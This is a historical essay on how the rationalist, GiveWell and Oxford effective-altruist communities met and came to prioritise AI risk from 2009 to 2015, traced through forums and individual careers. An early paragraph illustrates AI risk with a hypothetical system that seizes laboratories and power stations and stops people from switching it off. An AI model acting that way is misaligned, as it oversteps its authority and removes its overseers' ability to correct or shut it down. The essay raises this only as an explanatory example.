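# How the Rationalist and Effective Altruist Communities Came Together around AI Risk, 2009–2015

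## Who were the three groups before they met?

Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and the community that formed around it in the early 2010s. The rationalist community consists of the readers and writers of two websites, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, who try to improve their own reasoning. It is unrelated to the philosophical school of rationalism. Between about 2009 and 2015, the two communities began to share forums, staff and conferences, and many effective altruists came to see the danger from advanced AI as one of the problems most worth their money and work.

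At the end of 2009, the first group was a circle around the Singularity Institute, a small organisation concerned with AI. The second was GiveWell, where two former hedge-fund analysts tried to find out which charities worked. The third was in Oxford, home to both a research institute on threats to humanity and a new society whose members promised to give to the poor. *Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (Anthis, 2022), a participant's account, instead counts four early communities, with Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians, as a separate group.

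### The Singularity Institute and LessWrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky was 20 when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. The "singularity" is the moment when machines overtake human intelligence and the future stops being predictable. The founders wanted to bring it closer. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says in its own history that its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky concluded only later, between 2000 and 2003, that getting such a machine to share human values would be a problem, and the institute then turned most of its research to that.

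This may have been less of a reversal than it sounds. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's tax forms for 2000 to 2006 gave its mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders apparently hoped for a benevolent machine all along, and Yudkowsky changed his mind about how hard it would be to get one. He came to worry about AI risk, the possibility that AI more capable than people causes a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. For example, a system built to cure a disease might seize laboratories and power stations for its research and stop anyone who tries to switch it off.

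At about the same time as the institute, Yudkowsky started SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI. He found that the people he argued with there could not reason in ways he thought obvious. According to LessWrong's *history of less wrong*, he tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, and failed. He withdrew to do research, made less progress than he wanted, and then decided to teach the reasoning skills that the research would require, until there was a culture that could supply researchers without him. In his 2009 essay *Rationality*, on the site Read the Sequences, he wrote that after years of bogging down he had "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists".

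Yudkowsky taught through Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human judgement that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. His posts covered reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. Readers call them the Sequences because he arranged them in series to be read in order. One of their recurring lessons is that belief comes in degrees. Saying that a volcano has a one-in-twenty chance of erupting this year describes how much the speaker knows, and a good reasoner changes the number when the evidence changes.

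Someone who holds beliefs in this form can also choose by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a donation has a one-in-ten chance of saving fifty lives and otherwise saves none, its expected value is five lives, which is more than that of a donation certain to save four.

In early 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts as the first material for a new site, LessWrong. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, describes it in Yudkowsky's words as a "community blog devoted to refining the art of human rationality". According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*, a test version went live on 26 February and readers could post from 5 March. Yudkowsky asked them not to discuss the singularity or artificial general intelligence until the end of April, even though that subject had led him to build the site.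 LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named* records the resulting jokes, including one about "The Institute that Must Not be Named".

So a newcomer in the spring of 2009 found a site about thinking clearly, and might have read for weeks before learning why it existed. The institute regarded the site as part of its programme. Its tax filing for 2009, as a reader quotes it in the LessWrong discussion *siai fundraising*, lists the completed Sequences among the year's accomplishments, along with the annual Singularity Summit and a scheme for visiting fellows. Yudkowsky wrote in the 2009 essay that many of the rationalists he created would care about projects other than AI, and that this was fine. The site's audience was still growing. Activity on LessWrong peaked in 2011–13, and even then the site had little more than 15,000 page views a day.

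### Singer's argument and GiveWell

The donors around GiveWell and the people who took the Oxford pledge mostly started with a concern about poverty, and many of them started with Peter Singer's essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". Singer, an Australian philosopher, wrote it during the refugee crisis of the Bangladesh war and published it in 1972. He argued that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad, and that if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. People in rich countries can prevent such suffering by giving away money they would otherwise spend on things they hardly need, so he concluded that they ought to give it and do wrong if they keep it.

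The second step is the most important to the argument, and Singer supports it with a case that EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* recounts. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if it ruins a good suit. Singer argues that if this is right, it cannot matter that another child is far away, or that a thousand other people could help and do not. One objection is that saving the drowning child means giving up one suit once, whereas poverty persists, so the principle would require people to give up nearly everything they have. Singer accepts this, and thinks that our ordinary idea of charity as a generous extra is mistaken. Another objection accepts the moral principle but disputes the third step, on the grounds that the money may not save the child.

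That third step is a factual claim, and GiveWell's founders learned as donors how little anyone knew about it. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, eight friends who worked in finance were trying in their spare time to decide where to give. *Giving Well* (Gunther, 2015) reports that they asked about 60 charities what they did with donors' money and what evidence there was that it helped people. Most charities did not or could not answer, and the private foundations they asked would not share what they knew. In 2007 two of the eight, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left the hedge fund Bridgewater, raised $300,000 from former colleagues and began working on the question full time. When the New York Times' *2 Young Hedge-Fund Veterans Stir Up the World of Philanthropy* appeared that December, both were 26 and GiveWell had no other employees.

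Within weeks both men were in disgrace for praising GiveWell on internet forums without saying who they were. Members of one forum, MetaFilter, caught Karnofsky doing it. Alliance magazine reported that the board fined both men, demoted Karnofsky to programme officer and ordered him to take professional training. GiveWell survived, and afterwards published an unusual amount about its own mistakes.

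According to GiveWell (2009), it considered 136 charities in the United States and abroad in its first round of research, in 2007–08. The founders decided that they had relied too heavily on how charities happened to fill in a grant application, so they changed the method for the second round. Between mid-2008 and mid-2009 the staff read the research on foreign aid and concluded that health had the best record. They listed health programmes with strong evidence and a reasonable cost for each life saved or greatly improved. Then they collected the names of 510 organisations and looked at each one's website, keeping charities that clearly concentrated on a listed programme or published substantial evidence of their own results. They investigated the remaining charities in depth and ranked the best of them on whether their work was proven, whether it was cost-effective, and whether they could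 use more money.

GiveWell quoted a critic of its website test, who pointed out that checking whether 75% of a charity's funding went to listed programmes shows only that the charity shares GiveWell's priorities, not that it is cost-effective. GiveWell replied that its shortcuts were a way to find charities likely to meet its criteria, not the criteria themselves. That is fair, but the complaint identifies a real problem, because an excellent charity doing something new, with no evaluation, would have been dropped before anyone at GiveWell looked at it closely. Very few charities could have passed on evidence alone. According to GiveWell's *Are charities helping?*, 19 of the 320 international charities examined published any evaluation of their impact.

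GiveWell wrote for people who gave $250,000 a year or less, had no inside knowledge of charities, and had no time to visit them. It argued that these donors should stick to proven work, but it did not claim that unproven work was worthless. A large foundation with its own staff might reasonably fund such work.

In July 2009 GiveWell gave first place to VillageReach, which worked on getting vaccines and medicines to remote clinics. VillageReach's staff wrote that it was "incredibly refreshing" to be asked about something other than overheads (VillageReach, 2009). Stop TB, which supplied tuberculosis drugs, came second. By GiveWell's own account, the ranking did not deserve complete confidence. In a review of its work in early 2010, GiveWell admitted that nobody on its staff had yet visited any charity in the developing world, and that the only people who had checked its research in detail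 were outsiders to foreign aid, like GiveWell's own staff.

GiveWell's research brought its recommended charities only small sums, just over $1 million in donations in 2009 and over $1.5 million in 2010. Singer had featured GiveWell in his 2009 book *The Life You Can Save*, and of the people who told GiveWell in 2010 how they had heard of it, 38% named his outreach, more than named any other source. His outreach seems to have brought in more people than internet searches did, but less money. Of the new donations in 2010 that GiveWell could trace, $30,903 came through Singer and $56,672 through internet searches.

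"Cause" later became a central term in effective altruism, meaning a broad problem to which people direct money or work, such as malaria in poor countries or the treatment of farm animals. According to the same review, GiveWell sorted charities into causes "by broad philosophical goal" and had them compete only with others in the same cause. Comparing a school in New York with a clinic in Mozambique would have meant deciding how much education is worth relative to saving lives, and GiveWell thought donors should make that decision openly for themselves.

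### Oxford

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of effective altruism*. Two years earlier, he had argued that the future might hold so many lives that small changes in its prospects mattered enormously. The institute's best-known subject was existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Examples include a nuclear war that killed everyone and a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. AI risk only partly overlaps with existential risk, since an AI catastrophe might kill many people and still leave humanity able to recover.

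Bostrom's institute already had ties to the rationalists. An early list of contributors to Overcoming Bias includes Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg alongside Yudkowsky and Hanson. Sandberg also spoke at the *Singularity Summit 2009*, which opened with talks by Michael Vassar and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute. The description of three groups that had not yet met is therefore accurate for GiveWell and roughly accurate for the people who took the Oxford pledge, but not for the Oxford researchers who worked on extinction.

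Toby Ord and William MacAskill, both philosophers, launched Giving What We Can in November 2009 with Bernadette Young, a doctor. Its members pledged 10% of their income to fighting poverty. Ord wrote in 2007 that when he argued about ethics late into the night as an undergraduate, friends would ask why, if he believed all that, he didn't just give his money to people starving in Africa. They meant this as a refutation, but Ord came to think it was a sensible suggestion. He estimated that if he earned a professor's salary and kept living like a student, his donations over a career could cure about 42,000 people of blindness, at about £24 each. This implies giving away about £1 million.

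Giving What We Can launched in November 2009. Timelines Wiki lists a soft launch in February 2011, citing a history that MacAskill wrote in 2014, but MacAskill gives that date for 80,000 Hours, a later project on careers. Only 64 people joined Giving What We Can in its first year. They pledged $21 million between them, or about $330,000 each. The total is much larger than GiveWell's $1 million, but it adds up promises stretching over whole working lives.

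Members who pledge a fixed share of their income give twice as much if they earn twice as much, so the pledge makes salary a moral matter. The philosopher Peter Unger had already written in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996) that academics who could earn far more in business might be obliged to do so and give away most of the extra. Taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income is called earning to give. For example, a student who had planned to be an aid worker might instead become a banker and pay for several aid workers. Anthis recalls that around 2010 the people who discussed the idea called it professional philanthropy.

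### Common ground, and the question of proof

All the groups would have recognised the thinking behind Ord's £24, because they all put numbers on things that most people prefer not to count. They trusted those numbers to different degrees. GiveWell used estimates of cost per life "with caution" because it thought precise ones were hard to come by, while the Sequences taught readers to put a probability on almost anything and then act on it.

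The groups leaned towards consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. Most LessWrong readers who had a moral theory would have accepted the label. GiveWell professed no theory and left questions of value to its donors, but it judged charities by what happened to the people they served and had little interest in the intentions or thrift of the people who ran them. Singer is a utilitarian, but people who believe in rights and promises can also accept his argument about the pond.

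They were also young, and they did much of their thinking in public on the internet. MacAskill was 22 when Giving What We Can began, and LessWrong's readers were mostly in their twenties. When Karnofsky left the hedge fund, he wrote a mock dating profile of himself and two colleagues, titled *The veil of secrecy is lifted. Ladies, the race is on*. All three groups' blogs had long posts and long comment threads, where strangers expected answers to their objections.

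The habit of ranking causes against each other, which later set effective altruism apart, was missing in 2009. GiveWell declined to rank causes out of respect for donors' differing values. Yudkowsky advised against it in the 2009 essay, arguing that people do not behave like maximisers of expected value and that a fight over which cause is best may leave them willing to do less altogether. He thought it better to present one's project as a cool thing to do, and to keep claims of top priority for a separate forum for people who wanted that argument.

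If anyone had held the argument then, it would have been about proof. Suppose that a research project has one chance in a million of preventing human extinction. Nearly seven billion people were alive in 2009, so the project's expected value is nearly 7,000 lives, not counting anyone yet to be born. No health charity could save that many people for the price of a few salaries. But if the true chance is one in a billion, the expected value falls to about seven lives, and a donor in 2009 could not have learned from any experiment which figure was closer. The Singularity Institute asked for support based on an argument about the future, whereas GiveWell told its readers to give where somebody had already measured the results. An organisation that works against extinction can never fully meet that standard, because it cannot show which extinctions it has prevented.

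GiveWell's staff were not yet considering AI risk. In early 2010 they named the areas they might research next: disaster relief, orphans, microfinance, equality of opportunity in the United States, research on diseases such as cancer, and global warming.

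## Where did they first talk to one another online?

About half a year before GiveWell's staff drew up that list, a donor asked on Felicifia whether he should give his money to the Singularity Institute. Felicifia was a small forum for utilitarians, who think the right act is the one that produces the most happiness and the least suffering for everyone it affects. It seems to be the earliest site where people who followed GiveWell, the Oxford pledge and the Singularity Institute argued about what to do with their money and careers. Bostrom and Sandberg had already shared a blog with Yudkowsky, but it was about human judgement.

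### Felicifia

Seth Baum published the first post on his personal blog, Felicifia, on 3 September 2006, according to *Timeline of Felicifia*. He took the name from Jeremy Bentham's "felicific calculus", a method of adding up the pleasures and pains an act would cause. By the end of the year he had moved to a group site where readers could write their own posts. Activity there had died down by August 2008, and Baum asked the remaining users what to do next. Ryan Carey, a medical student in Melbourne, and Sasha Cooper opened a new forum that autumn, probably in October.

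The new software sorted discussions into boards, in threads that any member could revive a year later. Some boards covered applied ethics and philanthropy, and another covered the long-term future, including superhuman AI and existential risk. Anthis lists Ord, MacAskill and Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher, among the members who stayed involved in effective altruism. He also names Robert Wiblin and Peter Wildeford, who later worked for effective altruist organisations, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and went to prison for fraud. Bankman-Fried has credited the forum with introducing him to the community.

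The donor was Brian Tomasik, who worked in software, posted as Alan Dawrst, and cared above all about reducing suffering, including that of wild animals. In April 2009, a month after LessWrong opened to readers, Tomasik (2009) brought one of its essays to Felicifia for discussion in *Yudkowsky on "Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately"*. Yudkowsky advised donors to seek warm feelings, status and the most good through separate donations. A billionaire who wants a warm feeling should give a cheque to a poor student who is about to drop out of college, and one who wants status should back a fashionable prize. The billionaire should then separately, and without sentiment, find the charity with the most expected good per dollar.

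Tomasik thought he might take the advice himself. He found it hard to live with knowing that his efforts would almost certainly make no difference, as is usual for projects with a tiny chance of an enormous effect. He suggested giving 95% to such projects and 5% to projects whose benefits the donor could see. A member called Arepo liked the idea but wondered who it was for, since utilitarians did not worry much about warm feelings and other people were unlikely to think in these terms.

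That July, Tomasik (2009) asked the forum in *Charities* where he should donate at least $15,000 a year. For animal charities, he considered a hypothetical change in American law that would affect 200 billion chickens over twenty years and make each slaughter a quarter less painful, which he counted as equal to preventing 50 billion slaughters. If a $10 million campaign raised the chance of passing the law by 50 percentage points, each dollar would prevent 2,500 slaughters in expectation. He estimated that Vegan Outreach, a group that hands out leaflets, prevented between 2 and 358 slaughters per dollar, though he noted that its work also spared animals from life on factory farms.

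He had no figure for the Singularity Institute, and asked instead what research a donation would pay for, whether that research would happen without it, and whether he could steer the research towards the questions that interested him. Two weeks later he reported that there had been a lot of discussion by private email and that he was leaning towards the institute. By mid-August he had made a commitment.

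Arepo objected that each guess in a chain adds its own error, so even the leafleting estimate could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Arepo thought the Singularity Institute was much worse, because the leafleters were "virtually transparent" by comparison. GiveWell and the institute had not yet had this argument about proof with each other. The two people in this exchange disagreed about how far to trust a calculation that nobody could check, rather than about ethics, since both were utilitarians.

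### "Utilitarian careers?"

Anthis was still at school in Texas when he started the forum's best-known thread, *Utilitarian careers?*, in January 2010 under the name WeAreNow. He asked what career someone of perfectly average ability should pursue. The thread grew to 139 posts.

The first person to reply recommended an essay in which Tomasik argued for earning as much as possible and giving it away, and added that people like Ord were making the best charities easier to find. Carey mentioned direct service, such as controlling infections in poor countries, and then proposed persuasion, arguing that someone who wins over two other utilitarians has done twice as much good as someone who only serves. Anthis remembers these three paths from the thread by their later names: earning to give, direct service and movement-building.

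A member called utilitymonster gave a slightly different list, with research in place of direct service, and suggested how to choose from it. To decide between earning and persuading, the student should compare how many people a donor could pay or convince to become persuaders with how many people a persuader could convince to become donors. The student should choose research only if they would do it better than anyone a donor could hire or a persuader could recruit. Utilitymonster's hunch was that the student should try to get rich, preferably in finance.

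Tomasik had reached the same conclusion from Singer's drowning-child argument. He argued that if it is wrong to buy expensive shoes because the money could have gone to charity, it is also wrong, other things being equal, to take a job that pays less than you could be earning. Talent alone doesn't determine which job to take, since someone who packs meat one and a half times as well as anybody else will still earn far less than a very bad investment banker.

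Arepo answered that you have to multiply the value of a career by the chance that you will care enough to get going in it. People who enjoy their work may also give away more of what they earn, and telling newcomers that morality requires them to become bankers might drive them off. Pablo Stafforini, a philosopher in Oxford, thought that salaries vary more than people's ability to stay motivated, but admitted that he would like to see data, which nobody had. At least one student's experience supports Arepo. In *I'm simply not cut out for it*, LunarLeo (2011) describes planning for years to go into investment banking to do good, then giving up the idea before starting university because it would have meant being miserable and therefore failing.

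The members also judged uncertain incomes by their average. One cited a finding that founders of venture-backed start-ups made $5.8 million on average, although three-quarters made nothing. Tomasik reported that people around the Singularity Institute thought start-ups might have the highest expected returns of any career. Carey was sceptical, arguing that most start-ups never attract venture capital, that founders work double hours, and that people that able would earn a lot anywhere.

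In the careers thread, members readily referred one another between the groups. Tomasik pointed readers to GiveWell's mailing list. When Anthis asked about helping poor countries, Tomasik suggested asking GiveWell and Giving What We Can, then quoted another member's opinion that money would probably do more good at Bostrom's institute or the Singularity Institute. He admitted he was biased in their favour. Arepo expressed an equally strong bias against them, because none had shown why it was likely to achieve anything.

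In 2011 an 18-year-old philosophy student, posting on Felicifia as Gedusa, asked for advice on how to earn money to spend on reducing existential risk. Gedusa had picked up much of this philosophy from LessWrong and had already talked to MacAskill, who then went by Will Crouch and was in Oxford researching careers. MacAskill planned to put Gedusa in touch with Shulman, a specialist in AI risk.

### Edward Miller's scheme for comparing causes

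Felicifia's members also worked on how to compare broad causes with one another, which GiveWell avoided. In a 2009 thread on choosing charities, Edward Miller, who posted as EmbraceUnity, proposed judging causes by their "utility, attainability, and obscurity", an idea he had set out on a blog the year before. About four years later, Karnofsky wrote about choosing causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness, meaning how large a problem is, how much progress more work on it would bring, and how few people are already working on it. Effective altruists have used those three criteria, which match Miller's one for one, ever since.

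Miller's comment was not necessarily the source of the idea. One avid reader of Felicifia later could not remember seeing it. The reader thought it about 90% likely that neither Karnofsky nor Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford mathematician who developed his own version a year or so after Karnofsky, had come across it, and gave perhaps a 15% chance that the idea reached one of them by word of mouth, for example through Ord, who read the forum. These are guesses, but it is easy to believe that the two men came up with the idea independently, since anyone who asks what an extra dollar would achieve soon wants to know how big the problem is, whether money helps, and whether somebody else is already paying.

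### LessWrong

LessWrong had a much larger readership than Felicifia, and most of its readers had no particular plan to give money away. But charity came up there almost at once. In early 2009 Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute explained to Yudkowsky in a comment what GiveWell was.

In December 2010 a LessWrong member, Roko Mijic, ran a contest for the best short argument for giving to the charities that do the most good. Scott Alexander, who later became one of the best-known rationalist bloggers, won with "Efficient Charity: Do Unto Others...", which Timelines Wiki dates to 24 December. Jonah Sinick and a member called Mass_Driver also entered. In *When Did EA Start?* (2023), Jeff Kaufman, an early effective altruist, describes it as a contest to explain effective altruism, although nobody there had settled on that name yet. He calls it "very movementy" because people were working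 together to put shared ideas into a form that would spread.

Felicifia's members had mostly been advising one another. The entrants were writing for people who had never thought about the question, so they could assume less. A LessWrong reader did not need to be a utilitarian to accept that some charities do more good per dollar than others.

Readers called the subject "efficient charity" or "optimal philanthropy", and someone posted to announce a new website on careers for optimal philanthropy. People also moved between LessWrong and Felicifia. One LessWrong member recommended Felicifia because utilitarianism seemed to be a common theme on both sites, and someone replied that people in a Felicifia thread were debating whether the Singularity Institute was the best charity.

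### Facebook, a blog and the EA Forum

Anthis recalls that most of Felicifia's community moved to social media around 2011 and 2012. The "Effective Altruists" group on Facebook dates from November 2012, and by about 2014 most of the online discussion took place there. People mostly used their own names on Facebook, whereas Anthis had posted on Felicifia as WeAreNow and Tomasik as Alan Dawrst. They could also join a discussion without adopting a moral theory or learning a forum's customs. In one of his later Felicifia posts, Tomasik ended some advice on donations by inviting the reader to connect on Facebook.

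The group suited quick arguments among many people. In March 2014 Vipul Naik argued there that people on modest incomes, say under $30,000 a year, should build up savings before they started donating, and drew more than 100 comments, according to Timelines Wiki. That August members argued at length about animal rights. In July 2015 Yudkowsky, who had learned about GiveWell from a colleague six years earlier, posted an argument against appealing to "flow-through effects", the indirect benefits that may follow from helping someone, as when healthier children grow up to make their country richer. Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's founders, replied in the same thread, and both men's followers could read the debate.

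Facebook threads sink out of sight as newer ones appear, so they are a poor place to keep essays. The Effective Altruism Blog, which started around 25 June 2013, gave newcomers something orderly to read, but only invited people could write for it. Its contributors that summer seem to have included MacAskill, Wiblin and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute). The blog appears to have republished Alexander's prize essay in September.

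Carey, who had helped to build the second Felicifia, launched the Effective Altruism Forum at the blog's address on 10 September 2014. Anyone could now write a long post that later readers could still find. The volunteers who ran the forum based its software on LessWrong's, which was based on Reddit's. Effective altruists therefore had their own site that worked much like the rationalists' one, with readers voting posts and comments up or down. A month later Wildeford, whose surname was then Hurford, announced that Felicifia would accept no new users.

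The new forum did not bring everybody together. In one *Open Thread*, an administrator resisted a proposal to divide the forum's discussions into sections, and complained that effective altruists were already spread over a subreddit, many Facebook groups and personal blogs, Twitter, Tumblr and LessWrong. LessWrong's division into main and discussion sections had been one of its most unpopular features.

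### What survives of these conversations

The second Felicifia is the best preserved of the early venues that have closed. The site grew unreliable and was inaccessible by 2018, but Louis Francini put up a complete copy in 2020. Tomasik's posts there now carry his real name, which can confuse readers because the people replying to him still call him Alan.

Baum's earlier site fared worse. According to *History of Old Felicifia* (Tomasik 2018), spammers had largely taken it over by the time it closed in 2010, and a restored copy from 2012 soon stopped working. Tomasik posted a simplified but incomplete archive in 2018. The missing pages date from 2006 to 2008, before most of the threads described here, which limits what anyone can say about who had an idea first.

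Searching the Facebook group still turns up some old posts, but Anthis believes that much of the email and social media discussion from these years is gone. For example, the thread about Tomasik's $15,000 still has his questions and Arepo's objections, but much of the discussion before he chose the Singularity Institute took place in private email.

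## Which people moved between the groups?

Jonah Sinick, who entered LessWrong's essay contest of December 2010, first heard of GiveWell in 2007 from Brian Tomasik, a college friend who two years later asked on Felicifia where to donate his $15,000. GiveWell had only just launched and had little on its website. Sinick soon forgot about it, but five years later he was working there. His account of those years, *A personal history of involvement with effective altruism* (Sinick 2013), is unusually exact about who introduced him to what.

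### Jonah Sinick

In high school, Sinick met Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Amodei introduced him to utilitarianism, and Sinick took to it immediately but could not see how to act on it. He found that every argument about how to improve the world had counterarguments, and those had counterarguments too, so he decided that nobody could become confident about the subject by reasoning. In 2009 Amodei pointed him to GiveWell again. This time there was plenty to read, and Sinick was impressed that the founders seemed to be making sense of questions he had given up on.

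Several people had recommended LessWrong or Overcoming Bias to him from 2008 onwards, but he found algebraic number theory more interesting. In early 2010 Tomasik sent him some posts by Scott Alexander, who wrote on LessWrong as Yvain. As a follower of GiveWell, he liked the ones on utilitarianism, and he started reading the site.

Sinick named eleven people he had met through LessWrong, including Carl Shulman, Nick Beckstead, Luke Muehlhauser, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace. He thought it "genuinely unclear" whether he would have got to know them if Yudkowsky had not started the site. But two friends from school and college had pointed him to GiveWell and LessWrong.

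Sinick was soon making introductions himself. In June 2010 he ran into Jeff Kaufman at a wedding, made the case for GiveWell's approach, and followed up by email that night. Kaufman had been giving to Oxfam and had assumed that a good organisation would set sensible priorities. He recalls in *My Effective Altruism Timeline* (Kaufman 2013) that he read through GiveWell's site and began to see that a donor could find out which charities were effective. Sinick also put him in touch with Amodei, who was trying to bring together a community of people interested in finding effective charities. Kaufman spoke to Amodei on Skype but found the idea of a community strange.

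Sinick volunteered for GiveWell in 2011 and became a research analyst there in 2012. He learned that charities that look far better than the rest on a first calculation usually look less exceptional after investigation, and that an estimate based on a single line of evidence is unreliable. Someone judging a vaccination programme this way would check a spreadsheet estimate against how well similar programmes worked elsewhere and what people who know the country expect. Sinick concluded that he had always relied on a few strong arguments when he should have used many independent weak ones. People had tried to explain this to him before, but he understood it only after working with GiveWell's staff.

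In June 2013 he published his history on both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Blog. LessWrong commenters asked why the Gates Foundation had not simply given GiveWell's top charity, the Against Malaria Foundation, all the money it could use for bed nets. Yudkowsky thought the most likely explanation was that "People are crazy, the world is mad". Shulman replied that the Gates Foundation had paid for much larger net programmes, and that its support tends to attract other funders, so it does more good by starting projects. The foundation had given several million dollars to VillageReach before GiveWell ever recommended it. Shulman was then best known for his work on AI, but he evidently also followed GiveWell's research closely.

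### Carl Shulman

Shulman published his first post on Overcoming Bias on 15 December 2006, a few weeks after the blog opened, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications*. He had a philosophy degree from Harvard and had worked at a law firm and a hedge fund before he became a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, according to his biography on The World Transformed. In 2010 he wrote papers there on the risks of AI, including one with Yudkowsky and Anna Salamon.

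In November 2011 Carl Shulman began writing for 80,000 Hours, the Oxford project on careers, and in early 2012 he was its Director of Careers Research. He published five posts there in seven weeks, on the gains altruists can make from risky careers, the odds of becoming Prime Minister, entrepreneurship, programmers' pay in Britain and Silicon Valley, and how salary rankings mislead. Felicifia's members had argued about start-ups and bankers' pay two years earlier with very little data, and finding such data was now Shulman's job. The EA Forum page *Carl Shulman* lists the directorship and the fellowship without dates, so he may have held both at once.

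Also in 2012, Shulman and Bostrom published a paper on what we can learn from human evolution about how hard it is to build AI. That October, Shulman joined Robin Hanson as a regular author of Overcoming Bias. According to *Welcome Carl Shulman*, a post on the blog, the other authors had known him for many years.

In 2013 Carl Shulman applied long-run arguments to the charities GiveWell recommended. He argued on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, that saving lives in poor countries may have larger economic benefits than people think, because some of those saved will emigrate and become far more productive. He had already taken research on careers to Oxford when Alexander Berger and Sean Conley interviewed him for GiveWell that September about global catastrophic and existential risks.

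### Nick Beckstead

Beckstead belonged to the Oxford group at first, although he was studying for a doctorate in philosophy at Rutgers University in New Jersey. Ord and MacAskill described his early role in comments on *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards* (2023). Ord remembers him joining Giving What We Can at its launch in 2009, while MacAskill remembers him joining shortly afterwards. Beckstead started a chapter at Rutgers, the first outside Britain, with a talk that MacAskill thinks drew more than 500 people. He then became director of research, and he, Ord and MacAskill were the three founding trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the umbrella organisation for Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours.

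In the summer of 2012, Beckstead worked at GiveWell for a two-month trial, which he describes in 80,000 Hours' *Thoughts on my experience working at GiveWell* (2013). He spent two weeks studying whether breastfeeding improves children's cognitive performance later in life, and six weeks estimating the cost-effectiveness of vaccines against neonatal tetanus, meningitis and measles. Many published estimates did not make their assumptions clear. He rebuilt the models in spreadsheets and looked for current local figures on population, vaccination and death rates.

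He enjoyed it, and GiveWell offered to let him stay longer without promising him a lasting job, but he left. GiveWell wanted him to work on global health, and he wanted to learn how to evaluate and compare other causes. He would also have had less freedom and security than in academia. The founders told him that many recruits had not worked out and that he might not either. He went to the Future of Humanity Institute instead and finished a thesis on the importance of the far future.

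As a trustee in Oxford, he often recommended that the Centre solve a problem the way GiveWell had solved a similar one. At his suggestion, 80,000 Hours adopted a self-review process like GiveWell's. In May 2013 he wrote reviews of both 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, assessing measures such as members recruited, significant career changes and donations. He also kept up a long email correspondence with Karnofsky. MacAskill later credited him with building "vital bridges with GiveWell".

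In 2014 Nick Beckstead became one of the first employees of Open Philanthropy, as he writes in *About Me*. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell's partnership with the foundation Good Ventures. Its staff compared causes, which was close to the work he had missed in 2012. He was still a trustee of the Centre in 2017, when Robert Wiblin introduced him as "my boss, in a sense" on the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*.

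### Luke Muehlhauser

Muehlhauser grew up as an evangelical Christian, lost his faith, and started a popular blog called Common Sense Atheism. In *My Own Story*, part of *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, he writes that he found LessWrong in about mid-2010 because he wanted to know how he had been so confident in false beliefs. There he read a paragraph by the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer one. Muehlhauser spent a week looking for counterarguments and found none that convinced him.

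He spent the next month reading almost everything Yudkowsky had written. He then won a place as a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, quit his job in Los Angeles and moved to Berkeley, where the institute hired him. In 2011 its board asked him to become executive director.

Some of his readers followed him to LessWrong. He believes they had come to trust him on religion and thought that if he took the singularity seriously, there might be something in it. He also brought contacts such as Beckstead, whom he had interviewed about morality and global catastrophic risks on his philosophy podcast in January 2011, according to EA Forum's *Nick Beckstead*. He interviewed Beckstead again in 2013, about the thesis.

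In May 2015 Muehlhauser announced that he was leaving MIRI for a research job at GiveWell, starting on 1 June (*A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, 2015). Three years earlier Karnofsky had publicly criticised the institute Muehlhauser ran. Muehlhauser nevertheless called both organisations an excellent cultural fit for him, and promised to keep supporting MIRI with donations and close advice. So GiveWell gained someone who knew the AI risk researchers well and had not fallen out with them.

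At GiveWell he worked on Open Philanthropy, where he studied a wide range of subjects and later led its grantmaking on AI governance. In August 2016, while working there, he interviewed Shulman about which kinds of beings deserve moral concern. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Carl Shulman, August 19, 2016* (2016) lists Shulman as a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute. Both men had once worked for the Singularity Institute.

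### Christiano, Wiblin, Grace and Carey

Paul Christiano mostly contributed arguments. He was a graduate student in theoretical computer science at Berkeley, and Sinick had met him through LessWrong. He started the blog Rational Altruist in November 2012. In December 2012 GiveWell (2012) compiled notes of a conversation with Christiano, Amodei and six other people. In summer 2013 the Effective Altruism Blog carried Christiano's posts on whether to give now or later and on the effects of machine intelligence.

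Open Philanthropy consulted him about AI risk in May 2015. According to its notes (Open Philanthropy 2015), he thought that faster progress in AI might leave society less prepared for advanced AI, but that advanced AI might also help with other existential risks. He was highly uncertain whether faster progress would make extinction more or less likely overall.

On 19 August 2013 Christiano, Shulman, Beckstead and Wiblin spoke to Karnofsky by phone about flow-through effects and whether to put more effort into comparing causes and considering the far future. The introduction to the transcript, *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (Kaufman 2013), describes the call as a conversation between GiveWell, Giving What We Can and a few others who discussed effective charity on the internet. Karnofsky later recommended the transcript in a GiveWell blog post on the importance of the far future.

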